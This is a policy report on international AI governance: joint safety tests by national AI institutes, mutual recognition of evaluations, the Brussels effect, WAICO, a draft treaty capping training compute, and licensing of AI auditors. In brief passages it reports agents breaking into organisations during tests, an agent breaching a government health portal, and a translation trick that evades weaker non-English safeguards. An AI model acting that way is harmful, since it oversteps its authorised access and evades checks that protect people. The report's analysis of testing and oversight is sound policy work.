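The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first test as a pilot. For the second, Singapore's institute put questions to two freely downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. It used the questions to try to draw out help with crime and breaches of privacy and copyright, or to trick the models into dropping their safeguards. Another model graded the answers, and people who knew the languages checked the grades. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the human reviewers found 85.1 percent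 of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's.

The third test covered agents. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. The two models behaved safely in about 57 and 35 percent of tasks in their best languages, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The highest rate in the earlier exercise was about 99 percent, but the models, topics and amounts of data differed, so the drop is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe.

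Britain led the other strand, on hacking. The British and Australian institutes and the EU AI Office first ran the same two models with identical settings, then each changed some settings to see the effect. The AI Office would need something close to this exercise before it could accept a British test result, because it shows whether different laboratories can get the same answer.

The institutes wanted to learn how to test agents, and they did not go on to accept one another's findings. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the full report, makes clear that the results were secondary. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, although most of the leading developers are American.

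The members also played unequal parts. Adan and colleagues reviewed the published record and found that the institutes leading each test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third test, but no document shows it running a model in any of the tests. No document shows Canada doing so either, so national wealth can't be the whole explanation, and both countries may have preferred other work. But if Kenya accepted the results, it would be trusting a test that it had helped to design and perhaps could not repeat.

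### Versions, languages and safeguards

A test result describes one version of a model under particular conditions. If the developer retrains the model, the result may no longer apply. Changes to the safeguards around a model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous questions, affect some results but not others. Suppose AISI tests the Californian developer's model in March, once with the filter off to see what the model can do, and once with it on to see what users can get out of it. In May the developer loosens the filter. The first result still holds, but the second is out of date, and an authority that had accepted it would be wrong about the product on sale.

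Test settings can also affect the results. In the hacking strand, one model did worse as the testers made its output more random, while the other hardly changed. Faults in the test machines affected between 13 and 40 percent of the tasks that the models failed. Some of those failures may have been due more to the equipment than to the models, so another authority would need the logs as well as the score to judge the result.

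Language is perhaps the most neglected condition. In the second joint test, safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, with scores as much as 10 to 15 percent lower. One exception was privacy, which both models protected less well in English than in their best other language. Vij and colleagues found that the grading model disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9 percent of Japanese answers and 15 percent of Telugu ones. In the third test, automated grading was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

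More recent agents still do worse outside English. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on the same tasks in English and ten other languages, with three attempts at each. Success rates were 8.8 to 18.4 points lower outside English, and larger models did not close the gap. Experts checked only part of the machine translation, so poor translation may explain some of the difference.

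These two gaps affect recognition differently. Agents are most capable in English, so an English test of hacking skill probably doesn't understate the danger elsewhere, but an English test of safeguards may well do so. Weak safeguards in one language are also a problem for everyone. A criminal in Chicago can translate a question into Kiswahili and translate the answer back, so regulators in Illinois have a reason to care about Kenya's results.

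Whether an answer passes a test can depend on a country's law. One question in the second joint test concerned copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Canadian reviewers pointed out that Eliot's copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so helping someone copy the poem is legal there. The copyright lasts until the end of 2035 in Britain, so an answer that is acceptable in Canada could fail in Britain.

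### Mappings and common guidance

Governments have also tried to make AI standards easier to compare. NIST has published mappings, often called crosswalks, that show which parts of its risk framework correspond to which parts of other documents, including Singapore's AI Verify testing framework and Japan's guidelines for AI businesses. These mappings support what Faveri and colleagues call regulatory interoperability, meaning deliberate overlap and consistency between rules.

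A company that has documented its risks for NIST's framework can use a mapping to reuse that work in Singapore. But the mapping can't show whether the company did what it wrote down, and neither government has to accept the result. Two standards may also use the same heading for checks of very different depth.

The network produced its first common guidance in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators score answers the same way whenever they compare models. They may vary the instructions they give each model to see the best it can do. This is sensible and would help one institute understand another's score.

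The guidance leaves out tests of safeguards, tests of agents and the interpretation of results, which are the parts a regulator would most need before acting on a foreign evaluation. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) promises further work, particularly on agents.

Members have not settled what an evaluator should disclose, either. At an earlier meeting in San Diego, they could not agree on how flexible a template for evaluation reports should be, as UK AISI recorded in February 2026. Canada's institute has since proposed general principles in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* Under these, evaluators should be open about their methods but withhold sensitive details, such as questions about biological weapons. It is clearly right to withhold such questions from the public, but an authority must see them to judge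 the test, so governments would need a secure way to share them with each other.

### Access to the models

In May 2026, Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let both the American and British institutes test their models before release, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Neither institute agreed to accept the other's findings. Under this arrangement, both institutes examine each model, but they duplicate some work.

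It also depends on American goodwill. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, which says a British official confirmed this. The institute did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, though it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*).

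The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". If access ends, Britain might have to choose between trusting American findings and having none. Trusting them would be a form of recognition, but Britain would lack the independent expertise that let EASA change its mind about the MAX.

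No government appears to have a binding duty to accept another country's evaluation of a frontier model. The EU's AI Act lets foreign testing bodies assess some high-risk products for the EU market only if their country has an agreement with the EU, and this does not extend to general-purpose models.

Agreements of this kind can take two decades to complete. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to work towards accepting each other's inspections of drug factories. The FDA had to confirm separately that each member state's inspectors were adequate, and did not finish until July 2019. AI authorities could start much smaller, by accepting each other's results on one automated test with fixed scoring, run on a named version of a model. Either side could repeat the test if it doubted a result.

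## National and international rules on frontier training

An AI developer usually trains a frontier model in one or two countries and sells it almost everywhere. The country where the training happens can regulate it directly. Other governments have to use their control over something the developer needs, usually access to customers or chips. Several international bodies also deal with AI, but none can stop a training run.

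### How a law reaches training abroad

National law normally applies only within a country's borders. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London for training an image generator on its photographs, but dropped that claim during the trial because it could not show that any of the training took place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's argument that the finished model was an illegal copy, since the model did not store the photographs. Getty then won permission to appeal on that point.

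A government can get around the limit by attaching conditions to the sale. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU must have a policy for obeying EU copyright law, and according to the Act's preamble, this applies wherever the training took place. The hypothetical Californian developer could not defend copying European newspapers on the grounds that it did so in Texas, where the law may be looser. However, a preamble does not bind judges by itself, so a court may disagree. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, so the duty can arise before the training ends.

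These duties depend on the European sale. The EU has little hold over a developer that sells only to Americans.

Export controls on chips do not depend on where the developer sells. American rules cover advanced chips made in Taiwan, because the factories there use American technology. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the Commerce Department announced on November 16, 2026, that exporters would need a licence to send such chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, though it exempted American companies. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from renting the chips in other countries' data centres.

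Chip controls determine who can train frontier models and on what scale, but they rarely affect how carefully anyone does it. Governments could change that by attaching conditions to export licences. A rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025 would have tied some exports to security standards at foreign data centres. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply.

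The controls also give China a reason to make its own chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it can buy under licence, because it was building its own supply. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he added the Chinese were "probably many years behind", though he was defending the policy at the time. If China is closer than he says, American control over Chinese training will not last long.

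### The Brussels effect

Companies sometimes follow EU rules in countries that don't require it, because meeting one standard is cheaper than meeting several. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. She distinguishes it from foreign legislatures copying EU law.

Bradford gives five conditions for the Brussels effect. The EU must have a large market, the capacity to make and enforce rules, and a preference for strict ones. The target must be "inelastic", which *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* explains as meaning that producers have limited ability to move their business away from the regulated market. The product must also be "non-divisible", meaning the company cannot cheaply make a separate version for each market.

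| Condition | Rules on training | Rules on deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Large market | Holds, with about 450 million people | Holds |
| Capacity to enforce | Weak, since most of the evidence is in foreign data centres | Stronger, since officials can try the product themselves |
| Strict rules | Partly holds: duties on copyright, security and risk, but no cap on size | Partly holds: the EU has postponed most high-risk rules |
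| Inelastic target | Partly holds: customers stay, but a developer can withhold a model | The same |
| Non-divisibility | Mostly holds for the main training run, less so for later adjustments | Mostly fails |

Training and deployment differ most on the last condition. Suppose the Californian developer earns $1.5 billion of its $6 billion revenue in the EU, and a European rule forces it to leave certain books out of its training data. Selling the weaker model worldwide would cost it $200 million in sales. A second training run for the rest of the world would cost $1 billion, and leaving the EU would cost up to $1.5 billion. The developer therefore trains one model without the books and sells it everywhere, including to people in Ohio.

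A rule on deployment leads to a different choice. If a compulsory warning label cuts sales by 1%, showing it worldwide costs the developer $60 million. Showing it only in the EU costs $15 million, plus perhaps $2 million for engineering, so the developer doesn't show it to users in Ohio.

Companies do split their services by country. In January 2026 X said it would block Grok from making sexualised images of real people in countries where such images are illegal, and in 2023 OpenAI switched off ChatGPT in Italy alone. Companies also withhold models. In 2024 Meta kept its new image-reading Llama models from users in the EU, blaming regulatory uncertainty, while others could download them for free. Because Meta didn't charge for the models, it had little European revenue to lose.

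Training is also becoming easier to divide. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. A developer could therefore build one base model and finish it differently for Europe to meet rules about the model's behaviour. This would not work for security rules, because a thief could steal an identical copy of the European model from a less secure site in Oregon. Rules against theft may therefore be the best candidate for a Brussels effect in AI.

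The evidence so far is hard to interpret. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, well before the AI Office could fine anyone. The companies may have been preparing for EU enforcement, but many had also promised such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and California now requires them. The EU's commitment to strict rules has also weakened. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned in May that a "deregulatory turn" could make the EU lose its influence over other countries' rules, and the postponements of July 2026 fit that description.

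### Overlapping institutions with no superior

The international bodies that now deal with AI form what political scientists call a "regime complex", a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern the same issue, with none ranking above the others. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in 2004 in a study of the seeds and genes that plant breeders use. A biodiversity treaty gave each country sovereign rights over its plants, while world trade rules required most countries to let breeders own new varieties. Governments that disliked the rules in one forum pushed for different ones in another, and no court could decide which rules took priority.

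Geith observed in *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex* that no central regulator for AI had emerged. In 2025 he and his colleagues published the first systematic study of the field, recording the same features for more than a hundred institutions so that they could compare them. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study found no hierarchy among the institutions, which were concentrated in Europe and divided functions only weakly.

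The weak division of work among institutions seems the most worrying of these results. A hundred institutions would be manageable if one tested models, another kept a register of chips and a third collected incident reports. If most of them do similar work, adding another will not fill the gaps. But the number of institutions is a poor measure of power, because a discussion group and a law with heavy fines each count as one entry.

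Guey and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, coded a smaller sample of 15 laws, declarations and organisations. They scored each from 0 to 5 on its formal structure, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The EU's AI Act scored 5. They also placed each on a scale from rights and safety to sovereignty and development. Those that select members by shared values, such as the G7's AI process, were all closer to the rights and safety end.

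Only China's planned organisation, WAICO, and the Chinese declaration that preceded it were both open to any state and focused on sovereignty and development. The finding is plausible, but the method may exaggerate it. Emphasising "openness" moves an institution towards the sovereignty end of the scale, and open membership raises its score for breadth, so an institution that advertises its openness can move towards both sovereignty and breadth.

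### What the international venues can do

| Venue | Who takes part | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts | Publish a yearly assessment of the evidence |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members | Hold a yearly discussion |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | States that ratify it | Oblige those states to protect rights, democracy and the rule of law |
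| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 signatories, led by China | Coordinate national strategies, joint projects and training |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Exchange warnings and testing practices |

The UN General Assembly created an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance in August 2025. It limited both to non-military AI and told the panel not to prescribe policy. The United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026. The panel has no inspectors, so it depends on what developers choose to reveal. It could still help governments negotiate a limit on training, since they would need a common account of the risks.

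The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its convention on artificial intelligence for signature in 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed it. The convention binds governments, does not fine companies, and exempts national security. It takes effect about three months after five states, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. It had not yet taken effect in March 2026, according to the Wikipedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

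WAICO is developing faster. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The number later rose to 38. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* says the agreement takes effect on November 26, but gives the same date for Russia's decree accepting it, so the date may apply only to Russia. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iran proposed a department for AI ethics at WAICO's first summit, in Beijing.

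Guey and colleagues gave WAICO only 1 out of 5 for its machinery in June. The signed agreement would probably raise that to at least 3, since WAICO now has a charter, founding members and provision for a secretariat. The international law professor Magliveras (2026) notes that it has two organs, a Council and a Secretariat, and suggests that it could adopt binding rules without a new treaty. Such rules would not reach American developers directly. *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, in The Business Times, reports that no G7 or EU country was among the original signatories and argues that WAICO can shape how the world uses AI without formal authority. That seems right for countries that will buy their AI from China, but it gives WAICO little influence over training in California.

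### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have most of the world's leading developers, so an agreement between them could affect more training than one reached in any of the larger venues. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to share (InfoCom, 2026, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*).

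On November 10, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

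The most definite result was the leaders' agreement, according to Bessent, that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. During the same trip, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

Officials may have held the session promised for November, but neither government seems to have announced it. Neither has published rules for the incident channel. So by early December the dialogue had produced a spoken understanding about the military and a promise of more talks, but nothing on training.

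The incident channel will also need domestic laws. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. The United States has no federal law requiring such reports. California's usual 15-day deadline is far too long for a warning about a cyberattack in progress, and even the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours would be slow.

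A channel between Washington and Beijing would also leave out other countries affected by an incident. Australia, for example, would not be included, though VOA reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for health data.

### An authority over training runs

Some researchers want an international body with power over training. The most detailed plan is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders believe that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop the development of more capable general AI until it is safe to continue. People could keep using existing models.

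The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the American one. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and inspectors would monitor them. The treaty would also ban using more than 10^23 operations to further train an existing model. Otherwise, a developer could keep improving a finished model.

To enforce these limits, inspectors would keep track of chips. Each country would register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and move it to a facility that inspectors could monitor. The exemption for smaller clusters makes sense because they would take years to complete a forbidden run. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations. They would need only about 18 days to reach 10^22, so someone could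 still use a small unregistered cluster for a run that should have been declared. Someone who secretly linked ten such clusters could complete a forbidden run in about six months, so inspectors would also monitor chip factories and visit suspicious sites.

National authorities would still write the ban into their own law, find unregistered chips, prosecute offenders and regulate ordinary uses of AI. The international body would set technical rules, inspect and judge whether countries were complying. If a country refused to stop a dangerous project, the others could respond with sanctions and, in extreme cases, sabotage or force.

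A less drastic proposal would leave even the inspection of developers to national regulators. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues suggested an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies, by checking whether each country's regulator enforced common minimum standards. Members would refuse to import AI products from uncertified countries or sell chips to those countries. The UN's aviation agency audits national aviation authorities in a similar way, and the scheme would need far fewer international inspectors. But stopping a dangerous training run would depend on the national regulator, which may be reluctant to restrain the country's most valuable company.

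MIRI's team concedes that the political will for its treaty does not exist, and Trump's remarks in Shenzhen support that. A cap on training computation would also become less effective as training methods improve. If the computation needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a run of 10^24 operations three years from now would match one of 2.7 × 10^25 today. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. This is probably its weakest part, because inspectors would find research harder to monitor than chips.

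### One central body or several

The argument for a single body is stronger for training than for most subjects. A limit on training fails if one country with enough chips ignores it, and if there were several registers of chips, some chips could be missing from all of them. Cihon, Maas and Kemp's *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) also considers forum shopping, in which a government chooses whichever body suits it. Poorer countries also benefit from a single body because they can't afford to send experts to dozens of meetings.

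But a central body could take years to negotiate and would be hard to correct afterwards. It would also have to choose between wide membership and strict rules, since a treaty that suited both the United States and China might contain very little. Cihon and his co-authors concluded that a badly designed central institution could be worse than fragmentation. Separate bodies can experiment, and if one fails or loses a large member, the others remain.

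Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* calls efforts to consolidate "premature" and considers the present variety better suited to a fast-changing technology. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) describe the existing institutions as weak but would still strengthen them and improve their coordination, because competition between states makes anything more ambitious unrealistic.

Both are persuasive about standards, research and advice, where competing answers do little harm. They are less convincing about a limit on training, because bodies that cannot inspect data centres will not gain that ability by coordinating better. It might be best for one organisation to keep the register of chips and declared training runs, and for several others to test models and interpret the results. The register would be useful even before governments agreed on any limit.

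### Two inspectorates in the same nuclear plants

Euratom, the European nuclear community, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have shared the work of inspecting Europe's nuclear plants for about half a century. Both were founded in 1957. Euratom's inspectors, who work for the European Commission, check that companies use uranium and plutonium as declared. The IAEA checks that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

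Euratom and the IAEA clashed over the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which obliges countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections. Euratom's members argued that they already had inspectors and that a second set would add costs and expose commercial secrets. The Soviet Union and others objected that a group of allies would be inspecting itself, which was a serious concern because the group included West Germany.

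Under a compromise signed in 1973, Euratom would carry out its own inspections and the IAEA would verify the findings, partly by watching Euratom's inspectors at work. The IAEA also kept the right to make independent measurements. In practice, inspectors from both often did much the same job, and might check the same containers at a fuel factory on the same day.

In April 1992 the IAEA and Euratom agreed on the New Partnership Approach, based on the principle of "one job, one person". If a task needed only one inspector, only one would do it, and both organisations would use the result. They also began to plan visits together and share equipment, training and laboratory work. The IAEA could then use fewer inspectors in the EU while the break-up of the Soviet Union was giving it much more to inspect elsewhere.

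| Task | Euratom | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts of nuclear material | Collects them from companies | Receives them from Euratom |
| Visits, cameras and seals | Shares planning and much of the equipment | The same |
| Judgment on whether material is missing | Reaches its own | Reaches its own |
| Response to a violation | The Commission can penalise the company | The IAEA's board can report the country to the UN Security Council |

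The separate responses of Euratom and the IAEA have been useful. In 1990 the European Commission placed a German fuel company, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, under outside administration for four months after it exported enriched uranium without declaring it. The IAEA has no such power over companies, and the Security Council would probably not have met over one shipment. If a government had ordered the diversion, Euratom's response would have been weaker than the IAEA's, because Euratom's members would have been judging one of their own.

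### Inspecting chips instead of uranium

A similar division could work for data centres. A national regulator could collect a developer's records of its chips and training runs and pass them to an international body. Inspectors from both could use the same meters and seals. Each could check that nobody had tampered with the data, then reach its own conclusions. Without that check, a faulty meter would mislead both, and the second inspectorate would add very little.

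Chips resemble nuclear material in some ways that make them easier to monitor. They are physical objects, only a few factories make the most advanced ones, and large clusters use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. But a thief can copy a trained model onto a few drives and leave the original in place, so even a perfect count of the chips would not reveal the theft.

Nuclear inspectors also have a stable unit of measurement. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, whereas the amount of computing needed to train a dangerous model probably falls as research advances. AI incidents are also harder to classify than nuclear ones. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, credits the IAEA with a standard vocabulary that lets different organisations interpret a nuclear incident quickly, but notes that AI harms often have no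 clear boundaries. For example, a model that partly escapes its developer's control may not fit any category.

The biggest difference is political. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the United States, Russia or China to accept inspections, because it recognises them as nuclear powers. A treaty on AI training would have to begin with the United States and China, where most frontier training takes place. Euratom inspects plants on its members' territory. The AI Office can likewise enter a developer's premises in the EU, but it would need American consent to visit a data centre in Texas.

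The agreement that removed most of the duplication came 19 years after the 1973 agreement, even though the parties were allies that wanted inspections to succeed. AI regulators could save much of that time by deciding who does each job before the first inspection.

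## Who licenses the auditors of AI developers

Most of the people who audit AI developers in the United States will work for private firms that the developers hire and pay, unlike nuclear inspectors, who work for public bodies. Under California's law and the FRONTIER bill, government officials decide which firms are competent and independent enough to do the audits, while Illinois leaves that decision to the developer, within limits in the statute.

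### The certification chain

Certification normally starts with a standard, a written description of what a company or product must do. A certifier assesses the company against the standard and issues a certificate if the company passes. An accreditation body oversees the certifier.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems, including who is responsible for them, how staff assess the risks and what they do after a mistake. ISO, which publishes the standard with the IEC, doesn't certify anyone. Schellman, an American audit firm, certified Anthropic in January 2025. ANAB, an American accreditation body, had approved Schellman, and accreditation bodies from other countries check ANAB.

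This kind of certificate normally lasts three years, so Anthropic's was probably still valid when its models broke into three organisations during tests in 2026. Schellman may still have done its job well, because the standard requires a working process for managing AI risks, and a company can have one and still lose control of a test.

### Three kinds of audit

Suppose the Californian developer promises in its safety framework to test twice a year whether its agents can escape from a closed environment. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the developer ran both tests. In an adequacy assessment, the auditor judges whether two tests a year are enough. In product certification, the auditor decides whether a product built on the developer's model, such as a program that reads X-rays, meets the legal requirements that apply to it.

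Compliance audits are the easiest to do well, because the auditor can compare a text with the developer's records. But they favor developers that promise less. A developer that promises one test a year and runs it passes, while a more careful one that promises twelve and runs eleven may fail. So a clean compliance audit is worth little unless someone has also judged the framework.

The adequacy of testing is much harder to judge, because experts disagree on how much a frontier model needs. Product certification depends on precise legal requirements, which exist for medical devices but not for general-purpose models.

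### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | Who approves the auditor | Duty or choice | What the auditor examines | Who gets the report | Ground for removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | Choice | Risks of an AI system or model | No fixed recipient | Conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records and similar faults |
| California AB 1405 | The same agency, which only registers auditors | Auditors must register from 2029 | Controls needed to comply with state law | The audited company | Any violation of the act |
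| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody | Duty for large frontier developers from 2028 | Compliance with the act | The developer; state officials can see it | No approval to remove |
| FRONTIER bill, compliance audit | Nobody | Duty for large developers | Compliance with the developer's own framework | The developer, which sends officials a redacted copy | No approval to remove |
| FRONTIER bill, IVO | Under Secretary of Commerce | Duty for very large developers | Adequacy of the framework and safeguards | Developer and Under Secretary | Six grounds, including unsafe models |
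| EU notified body | National authority | Duty for some high-risk products | Whether the product meets the AI Act | The manufacturer; authorities learn the outcome | Failure to meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certifier | Accreditation body | Choice, unless a customer insists | The company's process for managing AI | The company | Failure to meet accreditation rules |

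In all of these schemes, the company being examined pays. SB 813 forbids payment that depends on the result, and the FRONTIER bill does the same for its compliance audits. The FRONTIER bill has no such ban for IVOs and leaves their conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's rules, which is odd, because IVOs have a more important job than the compliance auditors.

Anthropic has suggested public or pooled funding for evaluators, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a June draft of that bill. This would stop developers from choosing which evaluators they pay, but someone would still have to decide how to divide the money.

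Other states have done less. DLA Piper notes that Virginia has only told its officials to study whether an IVO system would work.

### California's designated verifiers and registered auditors

SB 813 and AB 1405 both became law on September 9, 2026. The enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to write criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for removing them. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical experts and stays independent of the companies it examines. The law sets no deadline for designating an IVO and doesn't require developers to hire one.

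Earlier versions of the bill would have made an IVO's approval much more useful to developers in court. In one, a developer could have defended itself against a lawsuit over injury or property damage by showing that a state-approved private body had certified its model. A later version would only have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person could have tried to disprove it. Under the enacted law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

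The June draft would also have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every industry that uses AI. The final law drops the commission and requires working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will bring knowledge that the state lacks, but they will also advise on the criteria for firms that may examine their employers.

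AB 1405 covers audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct such an audit without registering. An auditor must list the standards it uses and explain any claims about the accuracy of its methods, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The act doesn't require the agency to test an auditor's competence before registering it, and the public registry must carry a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

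The rules on independence are stricter. Auditors cannot review systems that they helped to build. They cannot assign anyone who worked for the audited company on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and their staff cannot seek a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the law would have barred auditors from taking such a job for a year afterwards, but under the enacted law they can take one as soon as the audit ends.

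The auditor gives its report to the audited company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. If somebody reports misconduct, the agency can investigate and remove the auditor from the registry, after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead, and the state accountancy board investigates them.

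### Compliance audits in Illinois and the FRONTIER bill

The Illinois auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and explain any material departures from it. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. The report must describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The state's attorney general and its emergency management agency can see the report, while the public gets a summary.

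The compliance audit in the FRONTIER bill is very similar, but the auditor would check the developer's compliance with its own framework rather than with the whole act. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the developer could restrict the auditor's note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. The developer would publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

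Illinois requires its auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and the FRONTIER bill has a similar phrase. Accountants have had such standards for decades, but four industry groups told California legislators that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standard procedures and rules of conduct. The groups opposed AB 1405, so they had a reason to stress the problem, but they seem to be right. The first Illinois auditors will therefore partly decide for themselves what a proper audit is.

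A very large developer would need both a compliance auditor and an IVO under the FRONTIER bill. The bill does not expressly stop one firm from doing both jobs, although the Under Secretary's rules might.

### Notified bodies and European standards

In the EU, a national authority designates each notified body, and the Commission and other countries can object. If a notified body later proves incompetent, the Commission can ask the national authority to suspend or withdraw the designation, and can do so itself if the authority refuses.

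Most companies with high-risk AI will not need a notified body. For example, the maker of a program that ranks job applicants assesses its own product. The maker of a facial recognition system can do the same if it fully applies the relevant harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Otherwise it must hire a notified body. A notified body usually assesses AI in medical devices because medical device law already requires it.

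A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the matching part of the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard, so its certificates do not create this presumption. The delay in the European standards leaves companies without a clear target and means that more makers of facial recognition would need an outside assessment.

None of this covers a general-purpose model by itself, though the AI Office can appoint independent experts to help it evaluate one.

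### The White House accord and resident evaluators

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

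The accord is voluntary, so a company could hire a weak auditor without breaking the law. The overseer could embarrass the company but could not revoke the auditor's licence. For most signatories, the accord may mean little more than doing early what Illinois will require in 2028.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Anthropic's plan includes desks, badges and company laptops, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. These evaluators could notice problems that a yearly auditor would miss, such as a safety test that staff quietly cancelled. But because the promise is voluntary, a company can withdraw access, perhaps just after the evaluators find something serious.

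### How a federal verifier would work

The FRONTIER bill has the most detailed licensing procedure. A firm that wants an IVO licence would submit a plan to the Under Secretary describing its tests, its staff, how it would get faults corrected and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that every part of the plan is adequate and that the firm is independent of the AI industry. Expert panels could advise on particular dangers, such as biological weapons.

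Each applicant proposes its own tests, subject to the Under Secretary's minimum requirements, so two licensed IVOs could examine the same model differently. But both would apply the same general criterion of whether the safeguards are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

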